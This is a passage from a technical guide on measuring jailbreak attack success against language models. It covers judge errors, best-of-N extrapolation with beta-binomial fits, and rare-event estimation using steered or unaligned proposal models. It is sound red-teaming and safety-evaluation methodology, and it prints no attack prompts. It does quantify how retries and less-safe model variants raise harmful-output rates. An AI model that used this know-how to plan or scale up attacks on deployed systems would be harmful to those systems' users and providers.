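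With 10 to 100 probes, one person may be able to read all the responses. The direct estimate then needs no correction for the judge, but the prediction still does, because it comes from reference rates that the judge measured. If reading everything takes too long, the evaluator can label a random subset and use the difference estimator with the judge's verdicts as predictions:

(judge's success rate on all probes) + (mean of human label − judge's label on the subset).

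This doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors on every model. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of it kept its coverage close to the stated 95% even with a poor judge. (False successes also accumulate when an evaluator tries each prompt many times, which the next section covers.)

### What agreement between judges establishes

The two judges in the jailbreak study ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but their absolute rates were far apart, differing by an average of 0.288 per model. This is almost the same as the gap between their mean rates, so the keyword judge must have given nearly every model the higher rate.

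The rank correlation supports using either judge to decide which models to defend first, but not treating either judge's ASR as the real rate. Both judges could share errors that don't change the ranking. An evaluator also can't convert one judge's rates into the other's by subtracting 0.29, since this would give a negative rate for GLM-5.

Which judge counts more successes can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared a classifier trained on human preferences with a language model that followed a grading rubric. For attacks translated into less common languages, the classifier recorded 94 successes in 150 cases and the rubric judge recorded 4. For an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, the classifier recorded none and the rubric judge recorded 56. As they point out, disagreement alone doesn't establish which judge is wrong, so the evaluator needs independent labels.

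### Blocked and missing responses

Sometimes the provider's content filter stops a request before the model answers. In the jailbreak study, Helm and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals, along with empty responses and API errors. This makes sense for measuring the safety of a whole service, but the resulting rate may not apply to the same model without the filter. For example, if a provider blocks four of ten probes and the model complies with three of the other six, the ASR is 0.30 when blocks count as refusals, but 0.50 among the six probes the model answered.

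Filter blocks also affect the DKPS map. Two models behind the same filter may return the same message to many probes and so appear close together, even if they would behave very differently without the filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its many filter blocks, would therefore be a poor reference for an unfiltered target. When studying how defences transfer, Helm and colleagues excluded results where a defence appeared to cut the ASR from above 0.3 to exactly zero, because they attributed these to provider filtering.

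Evaluators should count blocks, empty responses and technical errors separately. They should also resend probes that failed for technical reasons, since an outage would otherwise make the target look safer.

### Stale reference results

A reference result can still be used to fit DKPS after the provider withdraws the model, because the stored responses and the stored ASR describe the same version. But if a provider updates a model under the same name and the evaluator collects new responses while keeping the old ASR, the regression will be fitted to responses from one version and an ASR from another.

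Changes in the attack matter more, because they shift all the rates together. If attackers have improved their method since the reference evaluations, the prediction will be too low for a target tested with the new version. If the pool has since gained harder prompts, the prediction will be too high. A published pool can also end up in the training data of later models, which then refuse those prompts more reliably than new ones. That problem affects the direct estimate too, so comparing the two estimates won't reveal it.

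The evaluator can test for a common shift by resending some prompts, with the current attack and judge, to reference models that are still available. Some individual verdicts will change even without a shift. In Miller's evenly spread example, a third of verdicts would differ between two identical runs, but the net change should average zero. With 50 prompts sent to each of ten models, the standard error of the net change would be about 0.026 if the models' responses are independent, so a common shift of 0.10 would be obvious. If only the judge has changed, the evaluator can rejudge the stored responses without querying the models.

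### Hand-picked and adaptively chosen probes

Sending prompts that look promising biases the direct estimate upwards, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the evaluator is twice as likely to pick a prompt that works as one that doesn't. With a true ASR of 0.30, the direct estimate converges to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a similar test on user ratings of conversations, in which rejected responses were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. As the sample grew, the bias persisted and the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%.

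The estimators fail in different ways.

| Estimator | Effect of choosing the probes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | Converges to the success rate for the kind of prompt chosen | Reweight by the selection probabilities |
| DKPS | Still usable, but the map covers only the behaviour those prompts reveal | Fit the map and regression on the same probes |
| Rasch model | Depends entirely on the stored difficulties, which a new safeguard can change | Add randomly drawn probes |
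| Difference estimator | The average error on the probes no longer represents the pool | Reweight the errors |
| Combined estimate | The formula for w ignores the direct estimate's bias | Learn w by applying the same selection rule to each reference model |

Reweighting requires a selection rule that gives every prompt a known, nonzero chance. *ProEval* (2026) describes weights for probes drawn one at a time without replacement. If the k-th of m probes had a chance q of selection among the prompts still left in a pool of M, its verdict gets the weight

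1 + (M − m)/(M − k) × [1/((M − k + 1) × q) − 1].

When every remaining prompt is equally likely to be drawn, q = 1/(M − k + 1) and the weight is 1. In a pool of 2,622, a prompt twice as likely to be drawn gets a weight of about one half. If a person picks prompts by intuition, q is unknown, so these weights can't correct for how the prompts were chosen.

Deciding when to stop based on the results also causes bias. If the true ASR is 0.30 and the evaluator draws random probes until the first success, the direct estimate averages 0.52, because a success on the first probe gives an estimate of 1.

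### A checking procedure

1. Before querying the target, run a leave-one-family-out test on the stored results with the planned number of probes, and use the root-mean-square error as tau. For a target with a new safeguard, also hold out the reference models with the lowest ASRs as a group. If the prediction can't beat the population mean in these tests, use the population mean.

2. Draw the probes at random and test for conflict with the prior. If the lower or upper tail has a probability below 5%, drop the prior or switch to a weaker one prepared in advance. If there are too few probes for even a complete run of failures to reach 5%, report that the test could not have detected a well-defended target.

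3. Audit the judge on the target's own responses. Have a person label all of them, or a random subset, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Count blocked requests separately.

4. Report the direct estimate, the prior-based estimate and w alongside the combined estimate. For the running example, the entry could be "0.39 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.58, not corrected for judge error); direct 0.30 (3 of 10); predicted 0.45 (tau 0.12); w = 0.38". Include the source of tau, the result of the conflict test and the judge's measured error rates, so that readers who distrust the prediction can use the probes alone.

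5. Buy more probes if there is a conflict with the prior, or if the decision depends on how much weight the prediction gets. Suppose the developer will deploy the new system prompt only if its ASR is below 0.35. The direct estimate is below the limit and the combined estimate is above it, so the evaluator should send more. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 from the probes alone takes p(1 − p)/0.05² probes, or 84 at a rate of 0.30. The evaluator should fix the size of the second batch before sending it, draw the other 74 at random, and include every result.

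## Estimating success over many attempts from a few per prompt

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. ASR@N measures such an attacker's success as the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and it can be far higher than the one-attempt ASR. Measuring it directly for N = 1,000 would take about 2.6 million calls for the pool of 2,622 prompts, so evaluators make fewer attempts per prompt and extrapolate.

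A prompt's chance of success on a single attempt is x. Each prompt has n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded.

### Why the one-attempt rate isn't enough

If attempts are independent, a prompt fails N times in a row with probability (1 − x)^N, so

ASR@N = average over the prompts of [1 − (1 − x)^N].

The result depends on both the average of x and how x varies between prompts. The table compares three prompt sets, each with a one-attempt ASR of 2%.

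| Attempts (N) | Every prompt at 2% | Half at 3.9%, half at 0.1% | Half at 4%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The sets have almost the same ASR@N up to ten attempts, but it differs widely between them at a thousand. By then nearly all the easier prompts have succeeded, so ASR@N depends on how hard the remaining ones are.

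For a given ASR@1, ASR@N is highest (1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N) when all prompts have the same chance of success and lowest (ASR@1) when each prompt either always works or never does. The two earlier models with an ASR@1 of 0.30 are examples of these extremes.

Retries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted distributions imply one-attempt success rates of about 27% for the first attack and 15% for the second. By 15 attempts the second attack had overtaken the first, and at 1,000 attempts it reached 93% while the first reached 75%.

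### An unbiased estimate from the recorded attempts

Suppose the evaluator has made n attempts on a prompt and wants its chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k is no larger than n. The unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain only failures. Any such group has a probability of (1 − x)^k of containing only failures, so the fraction also averages (1 − x)^k. Averaging the estimates over all prompts gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@k.

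With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and the estimate is 0.78. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67. This calculation underestimates the success rate on average because random error in c/n raises the average of (1 − c/n)^k.

The formula came into use for testing models that write code, where researchers call the same quantity pass@k. It can't go beyond k = n, because nobody can pick 1,000 different attempts from 100. At k = n it only records whether anything worked, giving 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive its variance at that point as

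(1 − x)^n − (1 − x)^(2n).

For a prompt that works one time in a hundred, with 100 attempts, this gives a standard deviation of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the estimate of the prompt's one-attempt rate. Averaging over 159 such prompts would reduce the 0.48 to about 0.04, so ASR@n is still usable for a whole prompt set.

The attempts also have to differ. If an evaluator resends an identical prompt to a model at temperature zero, 100 attempts provide roughly as much information as one.

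### Why success follows a power law

For N larger than n, the simplest approach is to substitute c/n for each prompt's x and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^N. This badly underestimates the chance of success on hard prompts. A prompt that works one time in 200 has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and the estimate is then zero for any N. At 1,000 attempts, the estimate for such prompts averages 39%, while their real chance of success is 99%.

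A better extrapolation has to account for the prompts that haven't worked yet. For any single prompt, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − x. But in experiments on mathematics problems and jailbreaks, the average failure rate over many prompts fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After N attempts, the prompts that still haven't worked are mostly those with x below about 1/N. If the density of prompts near x = 0 is proportional to x^(a − 1), the share with x below 1/N is proportional to N^(−a), and so is the average failure rate. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in N implies a density of this form near zero.

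In the jailbreak data, the success rate against one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law. Every prompt worked on it within the attempt budget, so no group of extremely hard prompts slowed the rise.

In 2024, researchers extrapolated such curves by fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes. This method treats the points as independent even though they come from the same attempts, and it can produce success rates above 100%. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to binned success rates. Kazdan and colleagues extended that method to predict success at large N, but its predictions were consistently too low.

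### Fitting the spread between prompts

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". It has three steps:

1. Make n attempts on every prompt and count the successes, c.
2. Find the Beta(a, b) distribution of x that makes these counts most probable.
3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate ASR@N.

The Beta distribution here describes how prompts differ against one target, whereas the earlier Beta prior described uncertainty about a target's overall rate. The beta-binomial distribution gives the chance of c successes in n attempts on a randomly chosen prompt. Its formula is the one used in the test for prior-data conflict, with c and n in place of s and m. The evaluator multiplies these chances over all the prompts and uses a computer to find the a and b that maximize the product. Fitting the counts rather than the ratios c/n means that a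 prompt with no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence that x is small, without fixing it at zero.

The chance that a random prompt fails N times in a row is likewise the same product as for an unbroken run of failed probes. Its last factor, the chance that attempt N fails after all the earlier ones did, equals 1 − a/(a + b + N − 1), so when N is large, each further attempt succeeds on a share of about a/N of the prompts that haven't worked yet. A quantity that shrinks at this rate is proportional to N^(−a), which gives

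ASR@N ≈ 1 − G × N^(−a), with G = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 4, ASR@1 is 9%, ASR@10 is 41%, ASR@100 is 74% and ASR@1000 is 89%. If every prompt had the same 9% chance, ASR@100 would be above 99.9%. The approximation is poor at small N. At ten attempts, it gives 33% instead of 41%. Replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2 removes almost all of this error.

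When a is smaller, more prompts have a tiny chance of success, so ASR@N approaches 100% more slowly. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that risk grows rapidly when a is small, but their own formulas and results contradict this.

### Anchoring the curve to a measurement

The evaluator already has a direct measurement of ASR@n from the recorded attempts. Dividing the failure rate at N by the failure rate at n cancels G, which leaves

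ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

This anchored form combines a direct estimate with a fitted prior, but not as a weighted average. The estimate equals the measured rate at N = n, and the Beta distribution determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear with further attempts. The further N is from n, the more the estimate depends on a.

Suppose ASR@100 is 0.60 and a is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts multiply the failure rate by 0.1^0.4 = 0.398, so it falls from 0.40 to 0.16 and the predicted ASR@1000 is 0.84.

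Feng and colleagues compute an interval by putting the ends of a's 95% interval into the anchored formula. If the standard error of a is 0.04, the result is 0.81 to 0.87. This assumes that the measured ASR@100 is exact. If the evaluator used 159 prompts drawn from a larger pool, ASR@100 would also have a standard error of about 0.04. Including that error widens the interval to about 0.80 to 0.88, assuming the two errors are independent.

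The evaluator can also ask how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen success rate R:

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − R)]^(1/a).

In the example, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts per prompt. This figure is much less certain than the predicted rate, because moving a up or down by 0.04 changes it to about 11,000 or 32,000. In three tests with 200 recorded attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Their extrapolations were much shorter than the one in the example.

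### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used all 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the true ASR@1000, then used the anchored form to predict it from 100 of those attempts. The baseline was the formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^N.

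SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 results in its main table average 1.66, which is also the figure on Microsoft Research's page for the paper. That page links to a Python package that implements the method.

A separate comparison in the paper gives slightly different errors for the same setting, along with results for other budgets.

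| Attempts recorded per prompt | Predicted quantity | Baseline error (points) | SABER error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ASR@1000 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | ASR@500 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | ASR@1000 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| 200 | ASR@1000 | 5.5 | 1.3 |

The averages include some easy cases, such as one where both methods predicted the true rate of 100% exactly. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than overestimating.

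Feng and colleagues mostly tested extrapolation by a factor of ten or less, and they left out the best-defended frontier models because of cost. A few months earlier, Kazdan and colleagues had independently fitted the same beta-binomial model. On jailbreak, mathematics and coding data, the model's estimates were generally more accurate than those of the 2024 and 2025 methods. Kazdan and colleagues checked them against 10,000 attempts per prompt, so they couldn't measure success chances below about 1 in 10,000, which matter most when a system has millions of users.

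Both methods also assume that an attacker's attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure and adjusts the next attempt could succeed more often than the predicted ASR@N.

### How to divide the attempts between prompts

A single attempt per prompt provides no information about how prompts differ. With n = 1, the likelihood depends only on a/(a + b), so Beta(0.3, 0.7) and Beta(30, 70) fit equally well, even though they give very different values of ASR@10. We therefore can't estimate ASR@N from the ten probes in the running example, which were each sent once. The earlier advice to prefer new prompts to repeats applies only to the one-attempt rate.

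A moderate number of attempts per prompt is enough. Feng and colleagues compared three ways to divide about 800 calls. The average error was 3.0 points with 80 prompts and 10 attempts each, 3.4 points with 159 prompts and 5 attempts each, and 3.5 points with 40 prompts and 20 attempts each. (Their table lists this budget as 8,000, but multiplying prompts by attempts gives about 800.) With ten times as many calls, the average error was between 2.1 and 2.3 points for every division they tried.

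Having very few prompts is a more serious problem than having few attempts per prompt. The standard error of a is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so it is about four times as large with 10 prompts as with 159. In the anchored example, the standard error would rise from 0.04 to 0.16, and the interval for ASR@1000 would run from 0.67 to 0.92, even if ASR@100 were known exactly.

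The fitted values suggest that it is risky for an evaluator with few prompts to borrow the value of a from a reference model. With the same attack and judge, the fitted a was 0.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 for Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from an ASR@100 of 0.60, the predicted ASR@1000 is 0.72 with the first value and 0.99 with the second.

Kazdan and colleagues suggest making more attempts on the hardest prompts. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. They reason that prompts that work 25% and 75% of the time will both succeed within 1,000 attempts, so telling them apart doesn't help predict ASR@1000. In simulations, this rule helped most when a few very hard prompts were mixed with many easy ones. It helped little when most prompts were hard, because there were few easy ones to take attempts from. On real data, Kazdan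 and colleagues could not clearly separate the rule's benefit from that of the beta-binomial fit.

Choosing attempts this way would bias a plain average of the outcomes, but it doesn't invalidate the beta-binomial fit. The rule depends only on outcomes already recorded, so it doesn't change which a and b make those outcomes most probable. Because the prompts end up with different numbers of attempts, there may be no measured ASR@n to anchor the curve. In that case, the evaluator can use the unanchored formula with the fitted a and b.

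### Prompts that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of success, so SABER always predicts that ASR@N will eventually reach 100%. Some prompts may never work, for example because a filter blocks them every time. If a share z of the prompts can never work, a zero-inflated model is more suitable:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − z) × [1 − G × N^(−a)].

If a fraction z of the prompts can never work, ASR@N levels off at 1 − z. In the anchored example, if z were 0.2, ASR@N could not exceed 0.80, but SABER would predict 0.84 at 1,000 attempts and 0.97 at 100,000.

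Estimating z is the difficult part. A prompt that works one time in a thousand has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures hardly distinguish it from one that never works. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the prompts worked 30% of the time and the other half never did. When every prompt got the same number of attempts, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were too high and improved only slowly as the total number of attempts grew. Giving more attempts to the prompts that kept failing moved the predictions quickly towards the true value of one half.

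The Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. Feng and colleagues tested its fit in their 12 cases. It passed in nine, failed in two and was borderline in one, the case with the 6-point error. They attribute the poor fits to too many prompts that almost always or almost never worked, which suggests a distribution with two peaks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a zero-inflated Beta to two-peaked data. It gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, but they had measured 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions about larger budgets.

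The anchored form can hide such a misfit because it always passes through the measured ASR@n. An evaluator should therefore also compute ASR@n from the fitted a and b alone and compare it with the measurement. The evaluator can also fit the model to the first 20 attempts per prompt and compare its prediction with the measured ASR@100. Neither check can detect prompts that would first succeed only after several hundred attempts.

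### False successes accumulate

An error rate that hardly matters for one attempt can dominate ASR@N. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

A model that never gave harmful help would therefore have a recorded ASR@100 of about 63% and an ASR@1000 of almost 100%. To keep that ASR@1000 below 5%, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be under about 0.005%.

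False positives inflate ASR@N less if they fall repeatedly on the same prompts. In the extreme case, the judge might mislabel every response to one prompt in a hundred and make no other mistakes. The false-positive rate would still be 1%, but the errors would add only one percentage point to ASR@N. An evaluator can't predict the effect from the average error rate alone, for the same reason that ASR@1 doesn't determine ASR@N.

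False successes also distort the Beta fit. If the judge independently mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, every prompt appears to work at least 1% of the time, so the very hard prompts that slow the curve look easier than they are. The fitted a is then too large, and the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% too quickly. SABER's tests wouldn't reveal this, because the same judge labelled the recorded attempts and determined the ASR@1000 used as the true value. The tests therefore measure only how well the method predicts the judge's labels.

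Correcting the final ASR@N with the judge's one-attempt error rates doesn't work, because false successes build up separately on each prompt. Requiring repeated harmful verdicts removes some of them. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge. But a false success still passes if the judge makes the same mistake every time, and a real success can fail. If the judge recognises a real success 95% of the time, independently on each call, the chance of ten correct verdicts in a row is about 60%.

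A well-defended target has few enough recorded successes for a person to read them all. With 100 prompts, 100 attempts each and a 1% false-positive rate, a completely safe model would have about 100 recorded successes among 10,000 responses, all of them false positives. Reading and correcting those 100 would lower the recorded ASR@100 from about 63% to zero.

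## Estimating rates too low for any probe to succeed

When every probe fails, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the success rate, about 0.03 after 100 failures. The true rate could be far lower and still matter. A target that gives harmful help once in 100,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of refusing 100 probes in a row, but a service that handles a million such requests a day would produce about ten harmful responses. Averaging in a prediction from reference models (shrinkage) doesn't help, because it overestimates rates this low.

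### How many direct samples it takes

For a low rate p, the standard error of the direct estimate as a fraction of p is approximately

1 / sqrt(p × m).

A relative error of 10% therefore requires p × m = 100, or about 100 successes. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes 10 million samples. A 50% error still requires 400,000 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 300,000.

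Methods that need fewer samples use other evidence, such as a less safe version of the model, the model's internal activations or the pattern of risk across prompts. They still use hundreds or thousands of samples, and each relies on an assumption to make up for the lack of observed successes.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal model, which produces harmful responses often, and corrects for how much more often it does so than the target. Let P(x) be the target's probability of giving response x, Q(x) the proposal's, and h(x) 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The target's rate is

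p = sum of P(x) × h(x) = sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The evaluator samples m responses from the proposal, adds up the likelihood ratios P(x)/Q(x) of the harmful ones, and divides by m. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

Suppose the target has two kinds of harmful response, A and B, with a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. The table gives their probabilities under the target and two possible proposals.

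| Response | Target | Well-matched proposal | Poorly matched proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.499 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Harmless | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the well-matched proposal, both kinds have a likelihood ratio of 0.00002. About 50 of 100 samples will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 100 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. The relative error is 10%, and direct sampling would need 10 million samples to match it.

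The poorly matched proposal produces harmful outputs just as often, but it rarely produces kind B, the target's more common failure. The ratio is now 0.000004 for kind A and 0.008 for kind B, about 2,000 times larger. In 90% of runs of 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.000002, a fifth of the true rate. In another 9%, B appears once and the estimate is about 0.00008, eight times the true rate. These errors average out over many runs, but reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 64,000 samples.

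The problem isn't visible in the sample. In a run without B, all the harmful responses have the same ratio, so the calculated standard error is only about 10% of the estimate.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) discusses a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the target's distribution of harmful responses. In the example, exp(D) is 2 for the well-matched proposal, 175 for the poorly matched one, and 100,000 for direct sampling. Estimates start to become usable at around these sample sizes, and reducing the error to 10% takes more samples.

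The proposal is harder to match to the target when responses are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response's likelihood ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000.

Judge errors also matter more than usual. In the example, a harmless response has a ratio of about 2, so one false success among 100 samples adds 0.02 to the estimate, 2,000 times the true rate. A person should read every response that the judge labels as harmful.

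### First tests on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started the work on low-probability estimation for language models. Wu and Hilton fed random text from eight distributions to transformers with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The models were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the input. The tokens had rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so few that direct sampling would almost always return zero.

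Two of their methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. Two others extrapolated from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and didn't need to find an input that produced the token. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the output layer for n inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and calculates the share that would produce the token.

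Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme for 1 input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, each part is extreme about 6.6 times, probably never on the same input. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 artificial successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, a rate of 1 in 100 million. That estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but even uncorrelated parts can be dependent. If the second part is extreme on 1% of the inputs where the first is, the true rate is 1 in a million, 100 times the estimate.

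Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, which beat a simpler extrapolation based on a normal distribution. Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation methods, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the rare output.

Their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an evaluator wouldn't know those rates. They introduced an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. On the same test, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

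Parulekar and Liu also tested multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. A rate of 1 in 100,000, for example, is the product of five conditional probabilities of 0.1. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If the samples at every step were independent, estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% would take 4,500 samples per step, or 22,500 in total. In practice the copies are related. They also come from a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

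When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens. At a rate of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four successes, so the "true" rate has a relative standard error of almost 50%.

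### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Jailbreak evaluations usually concern whole responses rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates the chance that a given prompt gets a harmful response. Its proposal distribution is the target model with its activations shifted so that it refuses less often.

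To keep the proposal close to the target, they can mix its probabilities with the target's at each token and have the target generate the rest of the response after a set number of tokens. With an equal mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, and after the switch every ratio is 1. Switching after ten tokens therefore limits the ratio for the whole response to 2^10 = 1,024, however long the response is. They use 10% of the prompts to find the combination of shift strength, mixture and switching point that best matches the target's harmful responses.

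In a test on 313 harmful requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that it can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would include no successes about 95% of the time.

The test provides little evidence about lower rates. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples produce one success on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a direct estimate of zero, so the direct estimates for the remaining requests at that rate would average about 1.6 in 10,000. They also report some estimates below 1 in 100 billion, which 10,000 direct samples can't check.

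In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) compared their estimates for much rarer events with independently estimated rates. They train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, penalizing it for moving too far from the original. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method reduced computation by an average of more than 800-fold, including training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, a small model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

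An evaluator can also avoid using a proposal model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses at once from the original model and pause at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. They copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

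For example, suppose 2 of 100 partial responses look risky. The evaluator can replace them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five copies end up harmful and no other response does, the estimate is 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the responses. But if the groups don't predict harm, the method has little advantage over direct sampling, and most runs will still return zero for a very rare event.

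### Extrapolating from interpolated models

Pernice and Aranguri proposed a different use for a less safe model in a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They measure how often harmful responses occur on models between the less safe one and the target, then extrapolate to the target. At each token, they average the two models' logits (the scores that determine the next token's probabilities):

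s × (target's logits) + (1 − s) × (less safe model's logits).

This is the less safe model at s = 0 and the target at s = 1. In their data, once the harmful-response rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as s increased. They fit a line to those points and extend it to s = 1.

Suppose the rate is 0.25 at s = 0.6, 0.05 at 0.7 and 0.01 at 0.8. The rate falls fivefold with each step of 0.1, so the predicted rate for the target, two steps further at s = 1, is 0.01/25 = 0.0004. If the rate instead fell tenfold per step after 0.8, the true rate would be 0.0001, a quarter of the prediction. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the log-linear relation is an empirical observation and may not hold in other settings.

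The rule for ending the fit could also bias the prediction upwards. The fit stops at the first point with no harmful responses, so with 100 responses per point, the lowest measured rate that can enter it is 0.01. If the true rate at a point is 0.002, the point enters only when its measured rate is at least five times too high, which makes the line too flat.

The claimed 30-fold reduction in responses comes from tests on one model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen 3 4B, and reflects how well the method ranks prompts rather than how accurately it estimates their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that produced no harmful response in 100 attempts and tested whether the predictions could separate prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 attempts from prompts that produced none. Their method matched direct sampling at this task with up to 30 times fewer responses. It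 also outperformed importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the less safe model unchanged as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer may care less about one prompt than about the worst prompt among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each evaluation prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a common form for the upper tail. If p_n is the chance that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

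−ln(p_n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

with C and k fitted to the ten points.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, p_100 is 0.00001 and p_1000 is 0.001. Their negative logarithms are 11.5 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.6. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.5, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should work about 8% of the time.

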